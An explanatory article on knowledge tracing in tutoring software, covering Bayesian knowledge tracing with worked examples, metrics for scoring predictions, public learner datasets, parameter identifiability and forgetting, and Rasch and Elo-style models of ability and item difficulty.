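# Knowledge tracing in tutoring software: how it estimates what a learner knows, and the risks of acting on the estimate

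## What tutoring software estimates about a learner, and why

Knowledge tracing means estimating what a learner knows and updating the estimate after every answer. Tutoring programs for school mathematics, science and language tests rely on it. After marking each answer, the program uses the updated estimate to choose what comes next: more practice, a harder problem, a hint, or permission to move on. Researchers call the part of the program that makes the estimate a student model, whether it has four adjustable numbers or many millions.

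The idea grew out of mastery learning, a teaching method championed by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, in which learners master one unit before starting the next, however long that takes. This is hard for a teacher who has to keep a whole class together, but a computer can do it because it teaches one learner at a time. In the early 1970s, as Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson recount in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a few researchers set out to build software that taught like a personal human tutor. Bloom later estimated that a human tutor could raise achievement by as much as two standard deviations. VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, concludes that one class of tutoring systems is about as effective as human tutors, though most people had assumed software would be much less so. From the early 1980s, John Anderson's group built "cognitive tutors" for programming, geometry and algebra,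 each based on a model of the rules a competent student follows. Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes (2022), in *Knowledge Tracing*, attribute the notion of knowledge tracing to a 1986 report from Anderson and colleagues. Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced the classic model in *Knowledge tracing*.

### One learner, one skill

Take an invented learner, Ana, who is practising equations like 2 + 3x = 20. Her first line is 5x = 20. She has added the 2 to the 3, which ignores the rule that multiplication comes before addition, and the software marks the line wrong. Six equations later, her log might look like this:

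| Order | Item | Skill | Result | Seconds to first response | Hints used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 3x = 20 | Two-step equations | Wrong | 41 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 + 2x = 14 | Two-step equations | Wrong | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 5x − 3 = 12 | Two-step equations | Right | 38 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 + 4x = 31 | Two-step equations | Right | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 6x − 5 = 13 | Two-step equations | Wrong | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 + 5x = 28 | Two-step equations | Right | 19 | 0 |

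An item is one question or problem step that the learner answers and the software marks. Real logs look much like Ana's. The column guide to *2009-2010 ASSISTment Data*, from the American mathematics platform ASSISTments, lists the learner, the problem, the skill, the time to first response, the number of hints, the number of attempts and how many chances the learner has had to practise the skill so far. The "correct" column holds a 1 only when the first attempt is right. Asking for help scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so Ana's second row could read "wrong" even if she never entered a wrong answer. Carnegie Learning's commercial tutor, MATHia, has three levels of hint, the last of which gives the answer (Carnegie Learning, 2021). In MATHia's log, a skill appears only on the rows where the learner's action changes the mastery estimate.

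The log does not record what Ana knows. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn distinguishes steps, which happen on the screen, from learning events, which happen in the learner's head, where no program can observe them. Row 5 is a wrong answer after nine seconds. Ana may not be able to do the problem, or she may know how and have mistyped. Row 3 is a right answer, but she could have solved 5x − 3 = 12 without algebra by trying 1, then 2, then 3. The literature calls a wrong answer from someone who knows the skill a slip, and a right answer from someone who does not a guess, but the log does not mark which answers are slips or guesses.

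The skill column also depends on somebody's judgement. A skill is the unit of knowledge that an item exercises (research papers mostly say "knowledge component"), and a designer has to decide how finely to divide that knowledge. VanLehn's example is the step from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46, which could count as one piece of knowledge, or as separate pieces for setting up the division, carrying it out and rounding the result. If the unit is real, the time learners need for it should fall smoothly with practice, say from 50 seconds to 25, then 12, 6 and 3. A jagged curve suggests that the designer has divided the knowledge in the wrong place. VanLehn adds that developers usually lack the resources for such studies, so they base the division on what they want to teach. In *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek describes a model that wrongly treats two skills as one. Right answers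 on the first can end practice before the learner has done much of the second, yet the mistake barely affects the model's overall accuracy.

### Two levels of decision

Tutoring systems differ greatly in their internal design, but VanLehn argues that nearly all of them behave as if they ran two loops. The outer loop chooses the next activity, such as which equation Ana gets. The inner loop runs once for each step of the activity and gives marks, hints and explanations. Simple homework programs have only the outer loop.

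*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a current example, the CK-12 Foundation's free science courseware. Its outer loop keeps an estimate of the learner's ability and looks for a question of matching difficulty. After a wrong first answer, the inner loop shows one piece of help, such as a hint or a definition of a key term, and the learner tries again. The software then uses the first answer to update the ability estimate, and the cycle repeats until the learner has ten correct responses or the questions run out.

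Four kinds of decision can rest on the estimate:

- **Advancement.** Ana leaves two-step equations once her estimate passes a cutoff, the mastery threshold.
- **Item choice.** The software can look for a problem that combines many skills she has mastered with one or two that she has not.
- **Hints.** A strong estimate might mean that help starts halfway down a sequence of hints, or that feedback comes later.
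- **Teacher reports.** The software can flag a learner who is falling behind.

The four need different amounts of detail. Picking a problem requires a separate estimate for each skill involved, while a teacher has little use for 500 figures per pupil and will want a much coarser summary. VanLehn notes that instructors often want to hear early about failing students, but often do not want the software to assign grades that they would then have to defend.

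Much tutoring uses no estimate of what a learner knows, or only a very crude one. In the Andes physics tutor, learners pick their own problems from a menu and click when they want a hint. The 2009–2010 practice sets on ASSISTments let a learner finish after three right answers in a row. It therefore helps to distinguish the student model from the teaching policy, which is the rule that turns the model's output into an action. Two schools could run the same model on the same answers, but with different policies, one could move Ana on after six problems and the other after twenty.

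### Mastery probability and predicted correctness

Student models produce two kinds of number that are easy to confuse. The mastery probability is the estimated chance that Ana is in the unobservable state of knowing the skill. Predicted correctness is the estimated chance that her next answer will be right. In the classic Bayesian model, which revises the first number after each answer, one line of arithmetic connects them:

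predicted correctness = mastery × (1 − slip) + (1 − mastery) × guess

Suppose Ana's mastery probability is 0.95, people who know the skill slip 10% of the time, and people who don't know it guess right 20% of the time. Her predicted probability of answering correctly is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865. It would be 0.90 if her mastery probability were 1, and 0.20 if it were 0. A teacher who sees "95%" on a dashboard and expects 95 right answers out of 100 is therefore expecting too many, though the model may be working correctly.

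More importantly, only one of the two numbers can be tested directly. Ana's next answer will be right or wrong, and the prediction can be checked against it. Her mastery can't be observed, so anyone checking that estimate has to rely on her answers and on assumptions about slips and guesses. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) accepts that models are usually judged by how well they predict answers, but argues that their purpose is to estimate the knowledge state, and criticizes some researchers for dropping it and treating prediction as the whole task. The criticism seems fair, since the decision to advance a learner depends on whether she has learned the skill. But the field is still left judging models by their predictions of answers, which test the estimate of her knowledge only indirectly.

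Researchers use "mastery" to mean different things. VanLehn uses it for the probability that a learner will apply a piece of knowledge when it is needed, so mastery is a matter of degree. The classic Bayesian model treats mastery as a state the learner either has or hasn't reached, and estimates the probability that the learner has reached it.

### Three ways to score a prediction

The example below illustrates how to judge a set of predictions. It lists ten invented answers to items on Ana's skill, each from a different learner, with the correctness predicted by two invented models.

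| Learner | Actual result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Right | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Right | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Right | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| **Average prediction** | 5 of 10 right | 0.92 | 0.50 |
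| **AUC** | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Log loss** | | 1.08 | 0.50 |

Discrimination is how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Model A's column, every right answer has a higher prediction than every wrong one, so its AUC is 1. Model B's predictions are badly wrong for two learners, and its AUC is 0.80.

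A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often learners answer correctly, so answers predicted at 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Model B is well calibrated. Of the five learners at 0.80, four were right, and of the five at 0.20, one was. Model A is poorly calibrated, because its predictions average 92% in a group that got half the items right. A policy that ended practice whenever Model A's predicted correctness passed 0.85 would release all ten learners, including the five who were about to answer incorrectly.

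The AUC cannot detect this because it uses only the order of the predictions. Pelánek points out that halving every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged. He finds that it is still widely used for skill models, sometimes as the only measure, and argues against using it alone when software acts on the predicted values.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling one learner from another. A model that gave all ten learners 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated here, because 0.50 is the base rate, the share of answers in this group that are right.

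Log loss reflects both faults. The penalty for each answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a prediction *p*, that is −ln(*p*) if the answer was right and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was wrong. The log loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. Model A's penalty is 0.02 for Learner 1 and 2.30 for Learner 6, who answered wrong after a prediction of 0.90. Model A averages 1.08, which is worse than the 0.69 for predicting 0.50 every time, and Model B averages 0.50. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the prediction nears 1, and one wrong prediction made with total confidence would make the whole score infinite. Researchers therefore often keep predictions slightly away from 0 and 1. Pelánek observes that this amounts to building a small chance of slips and guesses into the model.

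### The public datasets

Most published comparisons of student models use a handful of public logs.

ASSISTments has released several datasets. The best known, from 2009–2010, holds 346,860 interactions from 4,217 learners, according to *EdNet* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2019). It comes largely from practice sets in which every problem targets the same skill, which makes it tidier than ordinary schoolwork. ASSISTments found duplicated records in the original files and posted a corrected version. In one format, a problem with two skills fills two rows, so a carelessly built model can use the answer in the first row to predict the same answer in the second. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest release, with 1.7 million interactions from 5,000 learners between 2019 and 2024, mostly on mathematics for grades 6 to 8. It includes the full text of the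 questions and what the learners wrote, whereas earlier ASSISTments datasets for knowledge tracing contained little more than problem numbers and right-or-wrong marks.

EdNet is far larger, with 131 million interactions from 784,309 users of Santa, a South Korean app that prepares people for the TOEIC English test. It comes in four versions, KT1 to KT4. KT1 contains only the sequence of questions and answers, about 95 million of them. KT4 adds everything else that Choi and colleagues could log, including pausing the audio, crossing out an option or buying a course.

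The Eedi data come from a mathematics platform for learners aged roughly 7 to 18. Wang, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions*, released more than 20 million answers for a machine-learning competition. Every question has four options, and its writer is supposed to choose each wrong one to reveal a particular misconception. *Assessing the Performance of Online Students* (2021) points out that Eedi's questions are meant for diagnosis, whereas most tutoring systems aim to teach new skills. Where known, the files also include each learner's gender, month of birth and eligibility for free school meals or similar support, so researchers can compare a model's errors across groups of learners.

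Junyi Academy is a Taiwanese learning site that, according to EduData's *Junyi*, dates from 2012 and runs on code that Khan Academy made public. Its log covers mathematics exercises and includes expert notes on which exercises build on others. Choi and colleagues count 25.9 million interactions from 247,606 learners, while Worden and colleagues count 16 million from 72,000, so two papers that report results "on Junyi" may have used different sets of answers.

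## Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

Corbett and Anderson built their model for a tutor that taught students to write short programs. The tutor estimated the student's knowledge of each programming rule separately and set exercises until the student had mastered every rule. Their model is still the most common way to model student learning, according to Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*.

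Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a skill as something a learner either knows or doesn't know. Mathematicians call this a hidden Markov model, "hidden" because the log shows the learner's answers but not whether the learner knows the skill. "Markov" means that the learner's next state depends only on the present state.

Each skill has four parameters, which all learners share:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example below |
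|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge (L₀) | Chance that a learner knows the skill before the first item | 0.30 |
| Learning (T) | Chance that a learner who doesn't know the skill picks it up from one item | 0.10 |
| Slip (S) | Chance of a wrong answer from a learner who knows the skill | 0.10 |
| Guess (G) | Chance of a right answer from a learner who doesn't | 0.20 |

"Guess" is a rather narrow name for the fourth parameter. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) uses it to cover more than luck, including partial knowledge, a weaker version of the correct rule, and errors by a speech recogniser that marks spoken answers.

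### The update after each answer

Write L for the current mastery probability. Before the learner answers, the model computes the predicted correctness, as in the previous section:

P(right) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

After the learner answers, the software uses Bayes' rule to update L. It calculates the new value, L′, by dividing the probability that the learner knows the skill and gives that answer by the total probability of that answer.

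After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Finally, the learner may have learned something from the item, whichever way it went:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose Ana's classmate Ben gets his first three equations right. Before the first, there is a 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 chance that he knows the skill and answers correctly, and a 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 chance that he doesn't know it and guesses correctly. His predicted correctness is the sum, 0.41. When he answers correctly, his mastery probability becomes 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.659. The learning step then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.341, bringing it to 0.693. The model repeats these steps for his next two answers.

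| Item | Mastery before | Predicted correctness | Result | Mastery after the answer | Mastery after the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.410 | Right | 0.659 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.685 | Right | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 0.843 | Right | 0.981 | 0.983 |

If Ben had got the second item wrong, the two products would have been 0.693 × 0.10 = 0.069 for a slip and 0.307 × 0.80 = 0.246 for not knowing. His mastery probability would have fallen to 0.069 / 0.315 = 0.220, and the learning step would have raised it to 0.298. That is almost exactly where he started before he got the first item right.

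Ana's six answers from the previous section (wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right) move the model's estimate of her knowledge from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.12, 0.44, 0.80, 0.40 and then 0.78. The model doesn't use the times in her log, so her fifth answer halves the estimate even though she answered in nine seconds, which might suggest carelessness.

In the model, most of Ben's rise from 0.30 to 0.98 comes from evidence about what he already knew, and very little comes from learning. Only four histories are possible: he knew the skill from the start, he learned it after the first item, he learned it after the second, or he still didn't know it at the third. The probabilities of these histories occurring along with three right answers are 0.2187, 0.0113, 0.0023 and 0.0045. The first is 92% of the total, so given his answers, there is a 92% probability that Ben knew the skill from the start.

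Even an endless run of wrong answers also can't push the estimate to zero, because the learning step adds something after every item. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) derives the value the estimate approaches, (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G). In this example that value is 0.114, and Ana's first two answers had already brought her estimate down to 0.119.

### Fitting the parameters

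The parameters in this example are invented. In practice, developers fit them to earlier learners' answers, one skill at a time. They usually choose the parameters that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the answers the learners actually gave. For Ben's three right answers, the likelihood is the product of the three predictions, 0.410 × 0.685 × 0.843 = 0.237. Multiplying such products across all learners gives the likelihood for the whole log. The parameters that maximize it also minimize log loss on the same answers.

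No formula gives these parameters directly, because nobody knows when each learner learned the skill. The standard procedure, called expectation–maximization, starts with arbitrary parameters and alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current parameters and all of a learner's answers, including later ones, to calculate the probability that the learner knew the skill at each item. Second, it uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the parameters. For the slip rate, an answer from a learner who was 70% likely to know the skill counts as 0.7 of an answer from a knower, and the new rate is the number of wrong answers from knowers divided by the number of all answers from knowers. The procedure re-estimates the other three parameters in the same way, then repeats both steps with the new values.

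No round makes the fit worse. But Shchepakin and colleagues explain that the procedure can settle on a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit even though very different parameters would fit better.

It also returns a single value for each parameter, with no margin of error. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents software that returns a range of plausible values instead. The analyst first supplies a prior, a distribution describing which values are believable before seeing the data, and the software combines it with the answers. In a test on ASSISTments data from 2020, the different estimation methods in the package predicted answers about equally well. The benefit is therefore that researchers can tell how far to trust a parameter, for instance when comparing learning rates in two versions of a lesson.

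A new tutor has no student answers from which to fit the parameters, so developers often pick them by hand, which Zhang and MacLellan, in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, call guesswork at best. Their defaults were 0.10 for initial knowledge, 0.05 for learning, 0.02 for slips and 0.05 for guesses. With these values, two right answers in a row raise the estimate above 0.95, a common mastery threshold, whereas Ben needed three.

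Zhang and MacLellan tried the default parameters on 30 simulated learners doing fraction arithmetic. The software ended practice after fewer than five problems of each type, while a rule of three right answers in a row took between 16 and 24. The parameters were one cause, and another was a coding error that updated every skill in a problem type whenever a learner completed any one step. Workshops at Carnegie Mellon had used that code for two years without anyone noticing the error.

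### What the model leaves out

With only four parameters, the standard model leaves out forgetting, so a skill can go from unlearned to learned but never back. It also ignores the time between items, so a gap of six weeks has the same effect as a gap of six seconds.

The model also assumes that a learner can't partly know a skill. A mastery probability of 0.5 means that Ana is as likely to know how to solve two-step equations as not, not that she knows half of what she needs. *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* proposes a hidden Markov model with many degrees of knowledge instead of two, which separates how much a learner knows from how certain the estimate is.

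The model uses the same chance of learning at every item. Van de Sande shows that a group's average success rate therefore follows an exponential curve, with the gap to its final level shrinking by the same fraction at each item. He doubts the model partly because of a study of physics students in which a power law, whose gains slow down more over time, fitted better even for individual students.

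The model also treats each skill on its own. If Ana masters two-step equations, the model's estimate of her skill at one-step equations doesn't change, though she could hardly have learned to solve two-step equations without it. When an item needs several skills, a wrong answer doesn't show which of them was missing. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an extension by Käser and colleagues that handles several skills in one network, so that the estimate for a skill depends on the estimates for its prerequisites.

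Mistakes in the list of skills matter too. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, trained a neural network to find extra groupings of items, then added these to Bayesian knowledge tracing as skills. Predictions improved on every dataset they tried, which suggests that the human labels were incomplete. But the extra skills have no names, so a teacher would learn little from seeing them on a report.

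### The identifiability dispute

Beck and Chang raised a more basic objection in 2007. They argued that even a large amount of data can't determine the parameters, because different sets of parameters can predict exactly the same performance but give different estimates of what learners know. The top half of the table below gives their three example sets. The bottom half follows from the formulas above.

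| | Low guess | Medium guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| **Share of learners right on item 1** | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| **Share of learners right on item 2** | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **Right on item 2, after a right answer on item 1** | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
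| **Right on item 2, after a wrong answer on item 1** | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Under the first set, more than half the learners know the skill before they begin, while under the third almost none do. Yet the sets give the same share of right answers at each item, apart from rounding.

Van de Sande's algebra explains why. Averaged over all learners, the chance of a right answer after *j* earlier items is

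(1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)^*j*

The guess rate and initial knowledge appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). If one goes up and the other goes down so that the product stays at about 0.416, the curve doesn't change. The average curve therefore determines only three quantities, which isn't enough to determine four parameters.

Beck and Chang calculate that learners would need 24 practice opportunities to reach a mastery probability of 0.95 under the first set and 32 under the third. (The learning formula gives 21 and 29, also a gap of eight.) A tutor using the wrong set could therefore give every learner eight items too many or too few.

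In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) replied that Beck and Chang had misdiagnosed the problem. A model is identifiable if different parameters always lead to different patterns in the data. Doroudi and Brunskill used an existing theorem about hidden Markov models to show that Bayesian knowledge tracing meets this condition under mild restrictions on the parameters. Van de Sande had similarly found that the ambiguity exists only in the average and disappears for individual learners so long as there are both right and wrong answers.

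The last two rows of the table show differences that the average hides. Under the first set, nobody guesses, so a learner who answers correctly must know the skill, and 95% of those learners will be right again. Under the third, the first answer is almost no help in predicting the second. Anyone with the individual answer sequences could tell the three sets apart by checking how often one right answer follows another.

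Doroudi and Brunskill are correct about the mathematics. But a theorem about what unlimited data could reveal doesn't guarantee a sensible fit to the data a developer has, as Beck and Chang's own experiment shows. They used a year of logs from the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud. The logs covered 360 children, most of them between six and eight, and 3,532 English words, each treated as a separate skill. Beck and Chang fitted the model to whole sequences by expectation–maximization, so the averaging problem did not apply. Many of the results were still absurd. The average child would have needed 302 practice opportunities to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist".

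Of these three words, "bought" had the most data and "twist" the least. Three words are weak evidence, but the order is what one would expect if the problem was too little data per skill.

To address this, Beck and Chang gave each parameter a prior, which works like adding imaginary observations to the real ones. For initial knowledge, they added nine imaginary children who knew the word and six who didn't. This pulls the estimate towards 0.6 for words with little data and hardly changes it for words with plenty. With the priors, the three words needed 24, 16 and 15 opportunities. How common a word is in English explained 16% of the variation in estimated initial knowledge with the priors and almost none without them, even though the priors were the same for every word.

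The AUC on new children rose only from 0.614 to 0.620. A tutor could therefore have given children thousands of needless repetitions or a couple of dozen sensible ones, with almost no difference in AUC, the usual measure of accuracy. This supports Beck and Chang's practical advice to use prior beliefs about learning, whatever the problem is called. Pradhan and colleagues still cite identifiability as one reason for using priors.

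### Degenerate parameters

Doroudi and Brunskill argue that people had confused identifiability with a different problem, semantic model degeneracy, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict the meaning of their names. For example, a slip rate of 0.6 would mean that learners who know the skill usually answer incorrectly.

If the slip and guess rates add up to more than 1, a learner who knows the skill is less likely to answer correctly than one who doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, a right answer then counts as evidence against mastery, and a wrong answer as evidence for it. For example, with a slip rate of 0.6, a guess rate of 0.5 and a mastery probability of 0.50, a right answer lowers the estimate to 0.44 before the learning step.

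Bad luck in the fitting procedure can produce such parameters, but so can a mismatch between the model and how learners actually learn. When Doroudi and Brunskill fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing to answers generated from other models of learning, the best fit could be degenerate. Suppose, for example, that learners improve gradually from 55% right to 95% right. A model with only two states has to treat the early, partly competent learners as not knowing the skill, and to match their answers it needs a guess rate above 0.5.

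Developers usually deal with this by restricting the parameters in advance:

- Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed in 2008 that slip and guess should each stay below 0.5. The Cognitive Tutor code that Beck and Chang describe was stricter and capped guessing at 0.3.
- Van de Sande requires slip and guess to add up to less than 1, which is enough to make right answers count in the learner's favour.
- He also caps the learning rate at 1 − S / (1 − G). With slip and guess both at 0.4, the cap is one third. A learning rate of 0.4 would break it, and a wrong answer would then raise a mastery probability of 0.50 to 0.64.
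- Shchepakin and colleagues add that initial knowledge should start above the floor that repeated wrong answers approach.

The last two rules guard against wrong answers that raise the estimate. Such a rise is absurd when the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.64, but less so when it starts near zero. If 5% of learners know a skill at the start and a tenth of the rest learn it from each item, more of them will know it after one item, including many who got that item wrong. With the slip and guess rates from Ben's example, a wrong answer moves the estimate from 0.05 to 0.11. Shchepakin and colleagues would forbid this, but it is reasonable if the software explains the mistake.

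The 0.5 cap also has exceptions. The Reading Tutor's speech recogniser often accepted words that a child had misread, so Beck and Chang chose a prior for the guess rate that averaged 0.68, a value the cap would have ruled out.

A cap prevents a nonsensical parameter value but doesn't correct its cause. If learners improve gradually, a guess rate capped at 0.5 still describes them badly. A developer who finds several skills with parameters exactly at the cap should probably re-examine those skills.

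### Adding forgetting

The commonest extension adds a fifth parameter, F, the chance that a learner who knows the skill loses it between one item and the next. The learning step becomes:

new L = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T

Even a small F can greatly change decisions. If F is 0.05 and the other parameters stay as in Ben's example, the estimate after this step never rises above 0.94, however many right answers he gives. Software that compared this estimate with a threshold of 0.95 would keep him practising indefinitely.

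A fitted F may not measure how quickly people forget a topic. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) tests whether a forgetting rate can be determined from learners' answers. The paper's model isn't Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats mastery as a continuous quantity that rises with practice and decays at a separate rate for each topic, but the same question applies to F.

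They proved that the answer is yes for two topics, if the practice is designed suitably. The schedule has to include a rest from both topics, and periods in which the learner practises one topic alone at varying intensity. The rest reveals the rate of forgetting because only decay changes mastery during it. If mastery falls from 0.8 to 0.6 over ten days without practice, the decay rate is ln(0.8/0.6)/10, or about 0.029 a day. On simulated data without noise, their method recovered the true parameters almost perfectly.

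Ordinary logs contain few long breaks between answers. Kostanian and Beklaryan fitted the model to data from 25,000 learners at Junyi Academy, where only 2.4% of answers came a day or more after the previous one. The fitted forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, but the correlation barely changed when the researchers shuffled each learner's answers into random order, which destroys any trace of forgetting. Replacing the 39 separate rates with a single shared one left the accuracy the same. When they kept the real practice schedule but simulated answers with the same forgetting rate for every topic, the fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

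A high forgetting rate and a hard topic both lower the share of right answers, and when learners practise continuously, the data aren't enough to separate the two. The fitted "forgetting rate" therefore reflected how hard some topics were. Learners did forget, since accuracy on the same topics fell from 75% after gaps of under an hour to 59% after gaps of more than thirty days, but there were too few long gaps for the model to use.

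Designed practice is at best a partial solution. The proof assumes that one can observe mastery directly. When Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated right and wrong answers under a designed schedule, they recovered nothing with their first choice of parameters. They then chose parameters that made forgetting easier to see, and the fitted rates correlated at 0.40 with the true ones after allowing for difficulty. So a tutor that planned rests and tests could learn something about forgetting, but an F fitted to everyday logs is best treated as a correction that may improve predictions.

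### Giving learners their own parameters

The last assumption is that all learners share the same parameters. Abdelrahman and colleagues point out that the model therefore tends to underestimate above-average learners and overestimate below-average ones. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) trace some unequal outcomes to incorrect assumptions like this one about how students learn.

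Corbett and Anderson accounted for differences between learners from the start by giving each learner a weight for each of the four parameters. Later versions adjust fewer parameters. Pardos and Heffernan varied only the starting point, for example by setting it higher for a learner whose first answer is right. Yudelson, Koedinger and Gordon gave each learner both a starting point and a learning rate, on top of the values for each skill. Khajah and colleagues instead adjusted the slip and guess rates to the learner's ability and the problem's difficulty.

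Starting points clearly affect early estimates. With the other parameters from Ben's example, one right answer raises a learner's estimate from 0.10 to 0.40, or from 0.60 to 0.88. But according to Abdelrahman and colleagues, giving each learner an individual learning rate improves accuracy more than giving each an individual starting point.

This may be because the starting point is used only once, while the learning rate is applied after every item. If 30% of learners know a skill at the start and the learning rate is 0.10, it takes 26 items until 95% of them know it. With the same learning rate, it takes 28 items if 10% know the skill at the start and 22 if 50% do. With 30% knowing it at the start, it takes 52 items at a learning rate of 0.05 and 12 at a rate of 0.20.

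A learner's own rate, though, takes time to discover. Six answers from Ana can't show whether she is a slow learner or an unlucky one. Hierarchical models therefore assume that individual rates cluster around a common average. The estimate of Ana's rate starts at that average and moves away only as her answers accumulate, over all the skills she practises. This guards against reading too much into a few mistakes, but it also means that the model at first treats a new learner like everyone else, however unusual she is.

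Some models called Bayesian knowledge tracing have a different structure. Sun (2025), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in Undergraduate Engineering Education*, gives each student an ability and each skill a difficulty, and predicts answers from the difference between them. The model has no hidden state for whether a student knows a skill and no learning step, so reversing the order of a student's answers would not change the estimates.

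## Models that score ability, difficulty and practice

Sun's model belongs to a large family that does without a hidden state of knowledge and predicts correctness directly. These models add up scores for such things as the learner's ability, the item's difficulty and the amount of past practice. They then turn the total into a probability with the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total of 0 gives a 0.50 probability of a right answer, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and −1 gives 0.27. Each extra point multiplies the odds (the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one) by about 2.7.

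### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

P(right) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing gives every item on a skill the same predicted correctness, although most learners would find −7 − 4x = 9 harder than 3 + 5x = 28. The Rasch model gives each equation its own difficulty. If Ana's ability is 0.5, her chance of answering correctly is 0.73 on an item of difficulty −0.5 and 0.38 on an item of difficulty 1.

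The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so developers have to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero. Readers can interpret an ability of 0.5 only if they know which items it refers to.

The two-parameter model adds a number *a* for how sharply an item separates weaker learners from stronger ones:

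P(right) = σ(*a* × (ability − difficulty))

Test designers call *a* the item's discrimination. Unlike the AUC, which describes a whole model, it describes a single item. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but the first has *a* = 0.5 and the second has *a* = 2. A learner of ability −1 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 12% chance on the second. For a learner of ability 1, the chances are 62% and 88%. The second item is therefore harder for the weaker learner but easier for the stronger one. A right answer to the second item is also better evidence of ability. In the Rasch model, by contrast, two learners who get the same number right on the same test receive the same ability estimate, whichever items they got right.

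Both models usually assume that ability stays constant. That is reasonable during a short test, but a tutor is supposed to change it.

### Elo ratings

A method from chess lets the estimate move. Players gain rating points when they win and lose them when they lose, and a surprising result moves the ratings most. Pelánek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, describes how tutoring software treats each answer as a match between the learner and the item. The software predicts the result with the Rasch formula, then updates both sides, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

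new ability = ability + K × (result − P)

new difficulty = difficulty + K × (P − result)

Suppose Ana's ability rating is 0, the item's difficulty rating is 1 and K is 0.4, a value that earlier studies used. Her predicted chance of answering correctly is 0.27. If she does, her ability rating rises by 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.29, and the item's difficulty rating falls by the same amount, to 0.71. Her predicted chance on that item is now 0.40. A wrong answer was more likely, so it would have moved each rating by only 0.11.

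With a small K the ratings adjust slowly, and with a large K they depend mostly on the last few answers. Many systems therefore start with a large K and shrink it. One formula that Pelánek recommends is 1 / (1 + 0.05*n*), where *n* is the number of answers so far, which gives 1 at the start, 0.5 after 20 answers and 0.17 after 100.

Using the same K for learners and items can hide progress. Each answer raises one rating and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum of all ratings never changes. If 1,000 learners practise 100 items and all improve by one point, the average learner's rating will have risen by only 0.09 once the predictions have caught up, and the average item will look 0.91 points easier. The predictions would be right, but a chart of the learners' ratings would miss most of their improvement. Shrinking K towards zero for items with many answers largely avoids this.

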